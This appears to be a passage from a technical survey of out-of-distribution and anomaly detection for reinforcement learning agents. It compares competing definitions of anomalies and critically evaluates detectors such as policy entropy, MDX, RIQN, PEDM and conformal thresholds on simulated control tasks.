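Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, objected that Haider and colleagues' definition provides no name for anomalies in what the agent observes, although many earlier papers had studied those. They propose two types:

- A *sensory anomaly* changes the observations that the agent receives but leaves the environment's dynamics unchanged.
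- A *semantic anomaly* changes the transition function $P(s'\mid s,a)$.

Generalised OOD detection is the task of detecting anomalies in either the agent's observations or the environment's dynamics. The second kind is called a "semantic anomaly", a term that comes from classification, where "semantic" refers to labels. "Dynamics anomaly" is a plainer name. One event can be both kinds of anomaly. In Nasvytis and colleagues' example, a hailstorm disturbs a self-driving car's camera images and also makes the road slippery.

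Their test environments show how fine the distinction between sensory and dynamics anomalies can be. In one, the simulator computes the next state and then adds noise to the copy the agent receives, which produces a sensory anomaly. In another, it adds the same kind of noise to the state before computing the next one, which produces a dynamics anomaly because the noise affects all later states.

The two types of anomaly have different causes but can have similar effects on a detector's scores. In the noisy sensor case, an action-conditioned predictor has only the sensor reading to work from, so it predicts $(s+n)+u$. Its error is $w+n'-n$, where $n'$ is the noise in the next reading, and the variance of this error is 3 instead of the usual 1. A dynamics model would therefore raise alarms even though the dynamics had not changed. Gusts of wind with a variance of 3 would produce errors with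 the same variance.

Prediction errors caused by a bad sensor and those caused by gusts differ only in how successive errors relate. Each sensor error $n$ enters two consecutive prediction errors with opposite signs, which gives them a correlation of −1/3, whereas errors caused by gusts are uncorrelated. A detector therefore needs a sequence of errors to distinguish a bad sensor from gusts.

### State-based and environment-based OOD execution

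The displaced start is normal under all the definitions that refer to the environment. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) tried to include both unfamiliar states and changed environments. In *environment-based* OOD execution, the agent works in an environment whose transition function differs from the one in training. In *state-based* OOD execution, the agent reaches a state that it met too rarely in training. The paper also includes states whose outcomes remain highly random however much the agent trains.

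Let $T_t$ be the transition function as the agent experienced it in training, $T_d$ the one in deployment, $\Pi$ the policy and $\delta$ a tolerance. Their first condition, inequality (3) in the paper, is

$$\mathbb P\big(T_t(s_2\mid s_1,\Pi(s_1))\ne T_d(s_2\mid s_1,\Pi(s_1))\big)>\delta \qquad (3)$$

Because $T_t$ comes from limited experience, it can differ from $T_d$ even if the physics is the same. Suppose the agent visited $s_1$ once, and two outcomes were equally likely. The outcome that occurred then has probability 1 in $T_t$, although its true probability is one half. Inequality (3) can therefore detect some unfamiliar states as well as changed physics.

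It misses transitions that are equally random in training and deployment, because $T_t$ and $T_d$ then agree. Prashant and colleagues want to detect those too, so they compare the next state with its expected value in training:

$$\mathbb P\big(\mathbb E_{T_t(s\mid s_1,\Pi(s_1))}[s]\ne s_2\big)>\delta \qquad (4)$$

Taken literally, this condition holds all the time in most continuous systems. The lane vehicle's next offset is its expected value plus Gaussian noise, and that noise is exactly zero with probability 0, so the left-hand side is 1 even in normal driving. Their actual detector is more sensible. It measures how far the next state is from a model's reconstruction of it and uses a threshold taken from training data. For discrete states, they suggest using the most frequent next state instead of the average.

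### Where the definitions disagree

| Definition of an anomaly | Displaced start | Strong steering | Noisy sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely visited state | Yes | No | For some readings |
| Sample from a perturbed MDP | No | Yes | No |
| Unfamiliar context | No | Yes | Yes, if states are readings |
| Sensory or semantic anomaly | No | Yes, semantic | Yes, sensory |
| State-based or environment-based OOD execution | Yes, state-based | Yes, environment-based | Yes, environment-based |

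The last entry in the table follows from Prashant and colleagues' list of causes of environment-based execution, which includes perturbed inputs.

The displaced start is the hardest of the three to classify. The lane vehicle recovers because its policy is a straight-line formula that works as well at 10 units as at 1. A neural network is not guaranteed to work on an input far outside its training data, so an engineer has good reason to want a warning. Nasvytis and colleagues begin by describing the task as identifying situations that agents have not encountered in training, which would include the displaced start, but their formal definitions cover only perturbations of the environment.

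Prashant and colleagues' verbal definitions and formulas can also disagree here, because whether the formulas flag an unfamiliar state depends on how the chosen model extrapolates. The verbal definition of state-based OOD execution clearly covers the displaced start. But if an engineer estimates $T_t$ with a linear model that has the correct coefficients, the model predicts as well at 10 units as anywhere else, and inequality (3) detects nothing. Their detector relies on an autoencoder reconstructing rare states badly, which does not always happen.

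### One reference distribution per policy

An MDP produces samples only when a policy acts in it. Haider and colleagues refer to samples from $\mathcal M_A$ without mentioning a policy, but they collect these samples by running the trained policy in its training environment and recording the transitions. In practice, "in-distribution" therefore means the transitions of that policy in that environment.

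Under the rare-state definition, the reference changes when an engineer swaps in an equally good policy, even though the task stays the same. For example, one policy may balance the pole on the left of the track and rarely visit the right, while another does the opposite. A detector fitted to either policy would flag the other as abnormal. This happens because there is no single correct action, which also ruled out the definition from image classification.

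Defining anomalies relative to a policy also requires choosing a stage of training, because the policy changes as the agent learns. In the cart task, an agent early in training drops the pole repeatedly, while a trained agent almost never does, so a steeply leaning pole is common in the agent's training history but rare in runs of its final policy. Müller and colleagues list two ways to obtain normal data. One can train the detector alongside the agent and cope with the agent's changing behaviour, or train it afterwards on fresh runs of the finished agent, which must then be collected. They treat this choice as a practical matter, but it also determines which states count as anomalies. Prashant and colleagues, for example, treat high speeds of a simulated pendulum as OOD because the trained policy rarely reaches them.

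Definitions that refer only to the transition function avoid this problem in principle, since $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the same for every policy, but an engineer can estimate it only for state-action pairs that occur under the policy.

### Contexts that no record can distinguish

Suppose a normal context $c$ and an anomalous context $c'$ share a starting distribution and produce the same observations from the same states. Suppose also that

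$$T^{c}(s'\mid s,a)=T^{c'}(s'\mid s,a)$$

for every state and action that the policy ever reaches. As in case C of the lane example, no detector that merely watches the agent can then tell the two apart, so none can reliably give $c$ a higher value of $p$ than $c'$. A jammed dock door is another example, if the robot's policy never sends it to the dock.

Müller and colleagues note in a parenthesis that a detector must infer the context "under the assumption of identifiability". Sodhani and colleagues spell out this assumption, which is that an encoder can estimate the true context to within some distance $\epsilon_c$ from the agent's first $k$ transitions in a new environment. They note that this assumes both that $k$ transitions are enough to determine the environment and that the encoder can carry out the inference.

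How long a robot takes to first try a jammed dock door depends on its policy, and a better network helps only after that attempt. A robot that tries the door with probability 0.2 at each step in the aisle makes its first attempt after five such steps on average, whereas one that tries with probability 0.001 takes a thousand, so no single $k$ suits a jammed door under every policy.

The assumption is also more demanding in Müller and colleagues' setting than in the original. Sodhani and colleagues' recorded transitions include rewards, which help to identify the context. Müller and colleagues assume that no rewards are available after deployment. In addition, Sodhani and colleagues measure the distance between two contexts by the largest difference over *all* states and actions:

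$$d(c_i,c_j)=\max_{s,a}\Big[\big|R^{c_i}(s,a)-R^{c_j}(s,a)\big|+W\big(T^{c_i}(s,a),T^{c_j}(s,a)\big)\Big]$$

Here $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least effort needed to reshape one probability distribution into the other. Two contexts can be far apart on this measure solely because of an action the policy never takes. Sodhani and colleagues checked that neural networks could infer the context in their test environments, but this supports the assumption only for those environments and the policies they used.

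A looser definition treats two contexts as different only if they differ in states the policy visits. A passive detector could satisfy this definition, at least in principle. But the altered road in case C would then count as normal before the software update and anomalous after it, even though the update didn't change the road. An operator planning the update needs the stricter definition.

*A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty* (2020) accommodates both views by measuring dissimilarity separately for the world and for what an agent observes. By those measures, the road in case C is new in the world but familiar in the observations. *Interactive System-wise Anomaly Detection* (2023) instead looks for an MDP that differs from the others in a group. It treats choosing actions as part of the detection problem, because a system's behaviour is not available until someone acts on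 it.

### Random transitions and unfamiliar ones

Epistemic uncertainty shrinks as data accumulate. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness of the environment itself, and no amount of data removes it. For a model with uncertain parameters $\theta$, the variance of the predicted next state is the sum of the two:

$$\operatorname{Var}(s'\mid s,a)=\underbrace{\mathbb E_\theta\big[\operatorname{Var}(s'\mid s,a,\theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb E[s'\mid s,a,\theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

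Suppose a robot has tried one door 100 times, and it opened 50 times. The robot has never tried a second door. The next state is 1 if the door opens and 0 if it does not, and the model initially treats every opening probability as equally plausible. It then predicts a probability of one half for both doors, with a total variance of 0.25 for each. The epistemic part of that variance is only about 0.002 for the first door, but 0.083, a third of the total, for the second. If either door stays shut, that outcome had a predicted probability of one half, so a score that uses only this probability cannot distinguish an unreliable door from an unknown one.

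The definitions also give different results for these doors. If rare states or actions count as anomalies, the untried door leads to one. Under the definitions used by Haider and colleagues and by Nasvytis and colleagues, neither door is anomalous as long as both behave as they did in training. Prashant and colleagues want to flag both. They argue for including the unreliable door because a policy is uncertain wherever its actions hardly affect the outcome, and an agent may be better off avoiding such places.

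That is a reasonable thing to want from a warning system, but it stretches the term "out-of-distribution", because the unreliable door is behaving exactly as it did in the training data. Even after more training, the alarm would return at every visit. Prashant and colleagues' experiments also do not show how much each of the two causes contributes. Their detector reached AUROCs between 0.77 and 0.94 on a test of state-based execution in four simulated tasks, but the test compared frequently visited states that had predictable outcomes with rarely visited states that had random ones.

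In practice, the problem also affects definitions that count only changed dynamics as anomalies. In their paper on transition irreversibility, Mittag and colleagues point out that a large prediction error may come from an anomalous transition, from normal dynamics with several possible outcomes, or from a model too small to learn the normal dynamics.

### Definitions in 2025 and 2026

Prashant and colleagues published their definition in 2025 and wrote that earlier studies had not agreed on one. Later papers agree in part. *DEEDEE* adopts Nasvytis and colleagues' two types and their umbrella term. Mittag and colleagues define an OOD condition as one in which any component of the agent–environment loop differs from the training set-up, and study corrupted observations, faulty execution of actions and changed dynamics. Papers on monitoring agents now commonly include observation faults, which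 Haider and colleagues had excluded.

Mittag and colleagues' definition is broad enough to raise the question from case B again. The policy is a component of the loop, so the definition, taken literally, would make the vehicle's condition OOD after a software update. Their formal setting avoids this by assuming a fixed policy.

*Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models* (Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues, 2023) counts only sudden, permanent changes to observations or transitions as novelties, which excludes one-off errors. A single corrupted camera image would not be a novelty under this definition, though Nasvytis and colleagues would class it as a sensory anomaly. Zollicoffer and colleagues also accept that an agent may not encounter a novelty at once, and that the novelty may take several actions to become apparent.

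*Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) defines an OOD event by the errors the robot's learned model makes in predicting observations and rewards. An event occurs when either error moves more than three standard deviations from its rolling mean. This definition is easy to apply, but a slow drift could shift the rolling mean and never count as an event. *Beyond Penalization* (2026) still uses "OOD" for states and actions unlike the recorded data, with no reference to a changed environment.

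Researchers have not settled on a name for the task. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues describe OOD detection as detecting departures from the agent's training distribution, and anomaly detection as a broader field that includes any fault that may compromise the agent's behaviour. Nasvytis and colleagues observed that authors often use the two terms interchangeably. Published scores are therefore hard to compare, because an alarm at the displaced start would count as a correct detection in Prashant and colleagues' tests but as a false alarm in Haider and colleagues'.

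## What happens when static detectors are applied to agents

Between 2019 and 2021, researchers adapted several detectors from image classification to deep reinforcement learning agents with few changes. The agent's neural network already computes quantities that resemble a classifier's, such as value estimates, action probabilities and internal activations. Each detector turned one of these into an anomaly score for a single state.

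### Value uncertainty

Many agents learn a value function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2019) used the epistemic uncertainty of this estimate as the anomaly score. Earlier work on regression models had found that epistemic uncertainty is roughly inversely proportional to the density of the training data.

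They compared two ways of estimating the uncertainty. A bootstrap ensemble gives one network ten output heads, trains each head on a different random part of the data, and takes the variance of the ten estimates. Monte Carlo dropout runs a single network several times, switching off random neurons each time, and takes the variance across the runs.

The task was to find a path on a grid of 12 by 4 squares, with a wall between the two halves. In training, the agent started on the left and the goal was on the right. In testing, they swapped sides. The ensembles were more uncertain in the swapped version throughout training, so a threshold could have separated the two versions. With dropout, uncertainty sometimes became lower in the swapped version as training went on, and more data did not reliably reduce it.

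A follow-up, *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020), used changes of increasing size. In the grid, the start and goal areas moved one column at a time. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft task, the landing pad moved. The paper reports F1 scores, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of anomalies caught). In the grid, the ensembles scored from 0.674 for the mildest change to 0.958 for a much larger one, and they reached 0.903 in Lunar Lander. The dropout detectors scored between 0.020 and 0.738.

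If half the test states are anomalous, a detector that flags everything has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.667, barely below the reported 0.674. But the mildest change was also close to undetectable. It shifted the start and the goal by one column each, within ranges five columns wide, so 16 of the 25 possible column pairs had also occurred in training. The paper still labels every state from the changed version as OOD.

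More encouragingly, the ensembles' uncertainty rose as the agent's total reward fell, so the score partly indicated how well the agent was doing. However, both papers used only deterministic tasks, where a detector doesn't have to distinguish unfamiliar states from random ones.

### Action entropy

Value uncertainty is available only for agents that learn values. For agents that learn action probabilities directly, Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, proposed the entropy of those probabilities:

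$$H(\pi(s))=-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

Entropy is zero when the policy always picks the same action in a state, and highest when all actions are equally likely. The hypothesis was that training lowers entropy in the states the agent encounters, because good behaviour is mostly not random, but leaves it high in other states.

The test used CoinRun, a platform game with automatically generated levels. The agent sees a small colour image and must reach a coin while avoiding obstacles and enemies. Each agent trained on four levels, and states from freely generated levels counted as OOD. The comparison used the eight agents, out of 40 training runs, that reliably earned the maximum reward.

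Entropy on the training levels fell during training, as the hypothesis predicts, but the detector got worse. After the policy's first update, when it had learned almost nothing, the AUROC was between 0.71 and 0.78. With the fully trained policy, it ranged from 0.52 to 0.76, and for most of the eight agents it was lower than that of the three conventional detectors, which had no access to the policy. The score was therefore unreliable for the trained policy, which is the one an operator would deploy. One possible explanation is that a trained agent also acts decisively in new levels, since they contain the same kinds of obstacles.

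### Distance between policy features

The third adaptation, MDX, replaces classes with actions in the Mahalanobis detector that Lee and colleagues built for image classifiers. Zhang, Sun and colleagues describe it in *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), and an earlier version dates from 2021.

The detector records the policy network's activation vector in each state while the agent runs in normal conditions. It groups these vectors by the action the agent chose and fits a Gaussian to each group. A new state's score is the Mahalanobis distance from its activation vector to the nearest group. A robust variant estimates the means and covariances so that a few contaminated training points cannot distort them much.

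The 2021 version covered three kinds of abnormal state in Atari games: states with random noise, states with adversarial noise (small changes computed to mislead the network), and out-of-distribution (OOD) states. Müller and colleagues report that the OOD states were made by replacing some observations in a trajectory with observations from a different environment, so passing this test shows that a detector can tell one game from another.

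### "Simple problems in disguise"

In 2022, Müller and colleagues argued that most work on anomaly detection for agents addressed traditional problems "in disguise" and used reinforcement learning only as a source of data. The detectors scored observations one at a time and ignored their order. The anomalies usually looked so different from normal observations that an off-the-shelf vision model could probably have found them. Müller and colleagues also considered it unrealistic to assume that an attacker could edit an agent's observations and compute gradients through its network.

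The five authors were partly criticizing their own earlier work. Three of them had co-written the entropy paper, and one of those three and a fourth author had worked on value uncertainty. The fifth, Tom Haider, later led the experiment described below.

Their objection applies well to the entropy and distance tests, because someone could shuffle the CoinRun images, throw away the actions and run the same evaluation. It applies slightly less well to the value-uncertainty tests, which did relate the score to the agent's reward.

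*Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) had already identified part of the problem, which was that researchers had no common test environments and had to invent their own. According to Haider and colleagues, the benchmark introduced more meaningful disturbances, such as altered gravity and external forces, but only in the video game Pong and a simple version of the cart task. The paper tested Sedlmeier and colleagues' existing approach on these disturbances instead of proposing a new detector, and the benchmark was still not publicly available in 2023.

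The 2024 version of MDX addresses some of the criticism. Zhang and colleagues added classical control tasks and autonomous driving scenarios to the Atari games. They also added a variant that does not assume Gaussian features and uses conformal inference, which sets the alarm threshold from the scores of held-out normal data. Standard conformal inference guarantees a false-alarm rate if new normal scores are interchangeable with the held-out ones. That guarantee may not hold here because consecutive steps of one run are not interchangeable.

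The objection about sequence still applies because MDX detects abnormal *states*. In case A of the lane example (strong steering), MDX would have an AUROC of 0.5, like any other detector of single states, however good the network is. Agents that receive several recent frames at once, as Atari agents usually do, are a partial exception because their features can include some motion.

### Faults in simulated robots

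Haider and colleagues tested detectors on faults in the dynamics. They used four simulated tasks: Cartpole, the pole-balancing task with pushes of variable strength; HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner; and Pusher and Reacher, both with a robot arm. For each task they trained a policy with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, until it stopped improving. They recorded 50 normal episodes, trained the detectors on 90% of the data and used the rest to set thresholds.

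Faults were applied one at a time. Each one multiplied either the mass of every body part or the policy's action by a constant, added either a constant or random noise to the action, or pushed on one part of the robot with a constant force. Each fault began at a random step and lasted until the end of the episode. Minor faults changed the normal values by 1% and severe ones by up to 100%, and the pushes were correspondingly weak or strong. The severe settings were chosen by hand to visibly affect the policy without ruining it.

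The table gives the AUROC for severe faults, averaged over the five types, with 100 episodes for each type.

| Detector | What it uses | Cartpole | HalfCheetah | Pusher | Reacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | State | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Mixture of Gaussians | State | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Isolation forest | State | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Nearest neighbours | State | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
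| Nearest neighbours + action | State, action, next state | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| LSTM | Sequence of states | 0.55 | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| LSTM + action | Sequence of states and actions | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| RIQN | Sequence of observations | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| PEDM | Next state, given state and action | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| *Change in the policy's reward* | | −2% | −15% | −9% | 12% |

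An LSTM is a neural network with a memory for sequences, and RIQN is a sequence model that Danesh and Fern introduced in 2021. PEDM, Haider and colleagues' own detector, uses a learned dynamics model to predict each next state from the current state and action. The paper reports the 12% for Reacher without a minus sign, but rewards in that task are negative and the text treats the change as a loss.

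On Cartpole, all four static detectors scored below 0.5, the score expected from random guessing. They ranked normal steps as more abnormal than faulty ones slightly more often than the reverse.

### Why the static detectors failed on Cartpole

Part of the reason is that the policy corrected the faults. Its reward fell by only 2%, and the cart and pole stayed among states that were common in the normal data. This is the effect in case A of the lane example, and here a policy trained in the ordinary way produced it under several kinds of fault. But hiding the fault can only lower a static detector's score to 0.5, so it doesn't explain a score of 0.39.

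The rest of the explanation is in the first few seconds of each episode, when the policy brings the cart and pole from their starting position to a stable balance. After that, very little changes until the episode ends at step 200. The opening states are normal but rare in the data, so a density-based detector gives them high anomaly scores. Most faults begin later, so nearly all of these high-scoring steps are labeled "normal".

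A rough calculation, which is not from the paper, shows that this effect is large enough. Suppose the opening lasts 25 steps, the detector gives every opening step a higher score than any later step, and it cannot otherwise tell normal from faulty. If a fault is equally likely to begin at any step, the opening accounts for about 23% of all normal steps but less than 2% of the faulty ones. The AUROC is then

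$$\tfrac12\,(1-0.234+0.016)\approx0.39$$

If the score instead fell steadily through the whole episode, the AUROC would be only 1/6.

Giving a detector the action is not enough to solve this. The nearest-neighbour detector with actions received the same three quantities as PEDM (the state, the action and the next state), yet it scored 0.65 on Cartpole against 0.96. It measures how far a whole transition lies from the recorded ones, which roughly follows how rare the transition is:

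$$-\log p(s,a,s')=-\log d^\pi(s)-\log\pi(a\mid s)-\log P(s'\mid s,a)$$

Only the last term depends directly on the dynamics. The first term is large in the opening phase because the state is rare, and it can hide a change in the last term. PEDM's score covers only the last term. Keeping the order of the states did not help much either, since the LSTM and RIQN both scored 0.55.

With minor faults, every detector performed poorly on every task. On Cartpole, scores ranged from 0.23 for the isolation forest to 0.55 for PEDM. Most were lower than with severe faults, presumably because the opening phase distorted the ranking and the minor faults did almost nothing to offset it. On HalfCheetah, where an episode lasts 1,000 steps, all the detectors scored between 0.47 and 0.53. The minor faults changed the policies' rewards by at most 1%, and Haider and colleagues consider it acceptable in most circumstances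 to miss faults with so little effect.

By that argument, a fault that barely affects the reward need not raise an alarm, which makes Haider and colleagues' best-known result, on Cartpole, a doubtful test of whether an alarm is useful. PEDM's lead over the static detectors was largest on Cartpole, but the faults did the least harm there, and even severe ones reduced the policy's reward by only 2%. Haider and colleagues acknowledge that an MDP can in theory change drastically without affecting the reward, and they set such hidden cases aside, but Cartpole comes close to being one. Still, an operator might want to know that a motor is failing while the policy can compensate for it. PEDM also did better on Reacher, where the faults did hurt the policy's performance, scoring 0.90 while the Gaussian and isolation-forest detectors were at chance.

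### What image methods take for granted

An image classifier's whole task is to recognise its input, so an input from an unknown class always justifies an alarm. Much the same is true of audio and text classifiers. An agent, however, has to act, and many new observations don't change what it should do. A self-driving car on a motorway passes through landscapes, cities and weather that it has never seen in exactly that form, but the right steering angle is usually the same.

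Scoring the policy's features instead of the raw image, as MDX does, might help a detector ignore irrelevant novelty. But training doesn't require the network to keep information that doesn't affect the reward, and some methods deliberately remove it. Müller and colleagues mention techniques that treat two states as equivalent if they lead to similar rewards and dynamics. If the network maps two states to the same features, a detector can't distinguish them from those features. In their example, a car whose only goal is to get from one place to another ignores signs of a forest fire beside the road because the fire is irrelevant to its reward, even though the operator would want to know about it.

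Grouping features by action also provides a weaker reference for detecting anomalies than grouping them by class. Photographs of dogs share visual features, but the states in which a game-playing agent moves left may have nothing in common except that moving left was a good choice, so there is less reason to expect their features to form one compact cluster.

Nor does a confident choice of action mean that the state is familiar. Take a made-up policy for the cart task that pushes right with probability

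$$\pi(\text{right}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where $x$ is the pole's lean to the right in degrees. An upright pole is the most familiar state there is, and the policy has its maximum entropy there, about 0.69. A lean of 10 degrees is something a trained agent almost never encounters, but the policy pushes right with a probability of 0.99995, and its entropy is about 0.0005. An entropy detector would rank these two states exactly the wrong way round. The policy is right to be decisive at 10 degrees, because the correct push is obvious. TD3 policies present a simpler obstacle, since they output a single action with no probabilities from which to compute an entropy.

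### When static detectors work

Static detectors do much better when a fault moves the agent into visibly different states. On HalfCheetah, where severe faults reduced the policy's reward by 15%, the plain nearest-neighbour detector scored 0.92 without using any actions, and PEDM scored 0.93. On Reacher, Haider and colleagues found that every detector improved as the external force grew and the reward fell, but PEDM did well even when the loss of reward was small. A static detector may therefore give a usable warning of a serious fault, but later than PEDM or only in worse cases.

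Static detectors also work when the observations are corrupted. Danesh and Fern tested RIQN on sensor faults such as added noise and readings stuck at zero, and reported average AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.95 on seven tasks. On Haider and colleagues' severe dynamics faults, the same method scored between 0.42 and 0.67. RIQN is not a static detector, because it uses the order of the observations, but the contrast shows that detection depends heavily on whether the fault is in the observations or the dynamics. Haider and colleagues could not reproduce the original RIQN results, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

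Static detectors also suit unfamiliar states under normal physics, which Prashant and colleagues call state-based OOD execution, because a density or distance score directly measures how unfamiliar a state is. In the displaced start example, a threshold on the offset would raise an alarm at the first step, while a dynamics model with the correct coefficients would raise none.

Static distances are still used for this purpose. *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (2026) uses the Mahalanobis distance to decide at each moment whether a learned policy or a different controller should run a physical system. The method builds on MDX but computes the distance in a learned representation of the system's observations instead of the policy network's features, so the score does not depend on which information the policy's training preserved.

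## Detectors that check what each action leads to

The strong steering in case A changes only how each offset follows from the last, and a dynamics model checks that relationship directly. An engineer runs the trained agent in normal conditions, records each state, action and next state, and fits a model $\hat P(s'\mid s,a)$ to the record. After deployment, the detector scores how badly each observed transition fits the model, for example by

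$$-\log \hat P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

or by the squared distance between the predicted and the observed next state. Like the static methods, this needs no examples of faults. The published detectors differ mainly in what the model receives as input and in how they turn its prediction into a score.

### RIQN: predicting from past observations

*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) uses a recurrent implicit quantile network (RIQN) to predict each feature of the next observation from all the earlier observations, without the actions. The network produces samples of possible values instead of a single forecast, so it can represent outcomes that are random in normal operation. The detector draws eight samples from each of five such networks, and the anomaly score is the average absolute difference between the samples and the observed value.

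Danesh and Fern tested their detector on a new benchmark of seven simulated tasks, with 10,000 normal runs per task for training and 1,000 anomalous runs for each type of anomaly. Four types are sensor faults, such as added noise or a slow drift. The other four change the dynamics through wind from either side, altered gravity, or altered body parts and motor power. Haider and colleagues later described the benchmark as observation noise only, which omits the four dynamics changes. Danesh and Fern avoided faults that make the agent crash at once, since those are trivial to detect.

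RIQN's AUROC for sensor faults was about 0.98 or higher on six of the seven tasks, but for changed dynamics it was only 0.78 to 0.87. When Danesh and Fern replaced the network's memory with a fixed window of recent observations, the average AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.78 on Acrobot, a swinging two-link arm, and from 0.87 to 0.80 on Ant, a four-legged walker. Using five models instead of one raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.08.

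RIQN's alarms were less convincing than its scores. Using a cumulative-sum rule, it raised false alarms on roughly 10% of normal steps. In the cart task the rate was 16% or 17%, which would mean about 80 false alarms in a normal run of 500 steps. Danesh and Fern wrote that practical use would require an improvement of orders of magnitude.

Because RIQN doesn't receive the actions, a policy update can set off false alarms, as in case B.

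### PEDM: the smallest of a thousand errors

Haider and colleagues built a detector, PEDM (probabilistic ensemble dynamics model), that predicts the next state from the current state and the action. It has five neural networks, each fitted to a different random resample of the normal transitions. Each network outputs a mean and a variance for every feature of the next state. The detector draws 200 possible next states from each network and computes the mean squared difference between each of these 1,000 samples and the state the agent actually reached. The smallest difference is the anomaly score.

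Haider and colleagues also tried scoring anomalies by the disagreement among the samples, as Sedlmeier and colleagues had done with value estimates. The variance of the samples gave an AUROC of 0.49 on Cartpole and 0.48 on Reacher, compared with 0.96 and 0.89 for the smallest error. Haider and colleagues suspect that the networks often make similar and overconfident mistakes in anomalous conditions.

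Another, more basic reason is that the variance is in effect a static score for state–action pairs. It depends only on the state and the action, so the detector could compute it before the outcome is known. If a motor weakens but the policy keeps the robot among familiar states, the variance stays at its usual level.

Taking the smallest error instead of the average allows for transitions with several normal outcomes. Suppose a door opens half the time, and the next state is 1 if it opens and 0 if it doesn't. A Gaussian fitted to these outcomes has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and the average squared error of its samples is 0.5 for either outcome. But among a thousand samples, some land very close to 0 and others very close to 1, so the smallest error is nearly zero either way. With enough samples, one would also land close to an anomalous outcome. Haider and colleagues acknowledge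 this and report that it did not happen with 200 samples per network in tasks whose states had between 5 and 23 dimensions.

They also compared the smallest error with the predicted density of the observed state. The two did about equally well on Cartpole, but on HalfCheetah the density scored 0.84 and the smallest error 0.93. A Gaussian density divides each squared error by the predicted variance. If a network predicts a joint angle with a standard deviation of 0.001 and misses by 0.01, that one feature adds 50 to the negative log density. The smallest-error score measures the same miss in the units of the state, so such a small miss has little effect on it.

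PEDM also detected most of Danesh and Fern's sensor faults well. The exception was slow drift, on which it scored between 0.57 and 0.87 on six of the seven tasks, because a drifting sensor barely changes any single transition. Nasvytis and colleagues, summarizing Haider and colleagues' results, report that PEDM tied with RIQN across all the sensor faults.

Choosing a threshold proved harder than ranking transitions. Haider and colleagues set it at the largest error in five normal validation runs, which gave an F1 score of 0.92 on Cartpole but only 0.60 on HalfCheetah. HalfCheetah's runs last 1,000 steps, compared with 150 or 200 in the other tasks, so its validation data contained more steps and higher peak errors. The threshold therefore depended on how much normal data they recorded. Using the mean error instead raised HalfCheetah's F1 score to 0.83, but that threshold flags every normal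 step whose error is above average, which is more false alarms than most operators would tolerate.

### Which error rate a conformal threshold bounds

Conformal calibration replaces these rules of thumb with a count. The engineer scores $n$ fresh normal points, $S_1,\dots,S_n$, and gives each new point the p-value

$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:S_i\ge S_{\text{new}}\}}{n+1}$$

If the new point is normal and all the points are independent draws from one distribution, its score is equally likely to take any rank among the $n+1$ scores. With 99 calibration points, a normal point outranks all of them 1% of the time, so an alarm at $p\le 0.01$ has a false-positive rate of 1%, even if the detector is poor.

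*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) explains that the conformal guarantee bounds the rate at which normal points cause alarms. It gives no bound on how many anomalies the detector catches, because the calculation uses no anomalies. In case A, a conformal threshold on the vehicle's offset would hold false alarms at 1% but also catch only 1% of the faulty steps.

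Prashant and colleagues nevertheless claim a guaranteed true-positive rate for their detector. It consists of five conditional variational autoencoders, networks that each compress the next state into a short random code and then rebuild it with the help of the current state. The networks don't receive the action, which the current state determines if the policy is deterministic and fixed. Each network's reconstruction error is its anomaly score, and the detector raises an alarm only if all five errors exceed the threshold.

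The algorithm sorts the errors from normal operation in ascending order and puts the threshold a fraction $\delta$ of the way up, which is supposed to guarantee a true-positive rate of $1-\delta$. With $\delta=0.05$, 95% of *normal* errors are above the threshold. At least 95% of the errors from anomalies would also be above it if anomalies always produced larger errors than normal steps, but that assumption can't be tested using only normal data.

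The threshold also causes many false alarms. A normal step goes unflagged only if at least one of its five errors falls below the threshold, which happens at most 5 × 5% = 25% of the time, so the detector flags at least three quarters of normal steps. Setting $\delta$ to 0.95 lowers the false-positive rate to 5% or less, but it also lowers the guaranteed true-positive rate to 5%. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed true-positive rate brings many false positives, and they use several networks partly to reduce them.

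The AUROC results don't depend on the guarantee. In altered environments, the detector scored between 0.73 and 0.81 on four tasks and beat PEDM on all of them, by 0.11 on LunarLander but by less than 0.02 on Ant. The gap is wider on every task in the paper's overall scores, but those scores also include the test of unfamiliar states, for which the paper reports no PEDM results.

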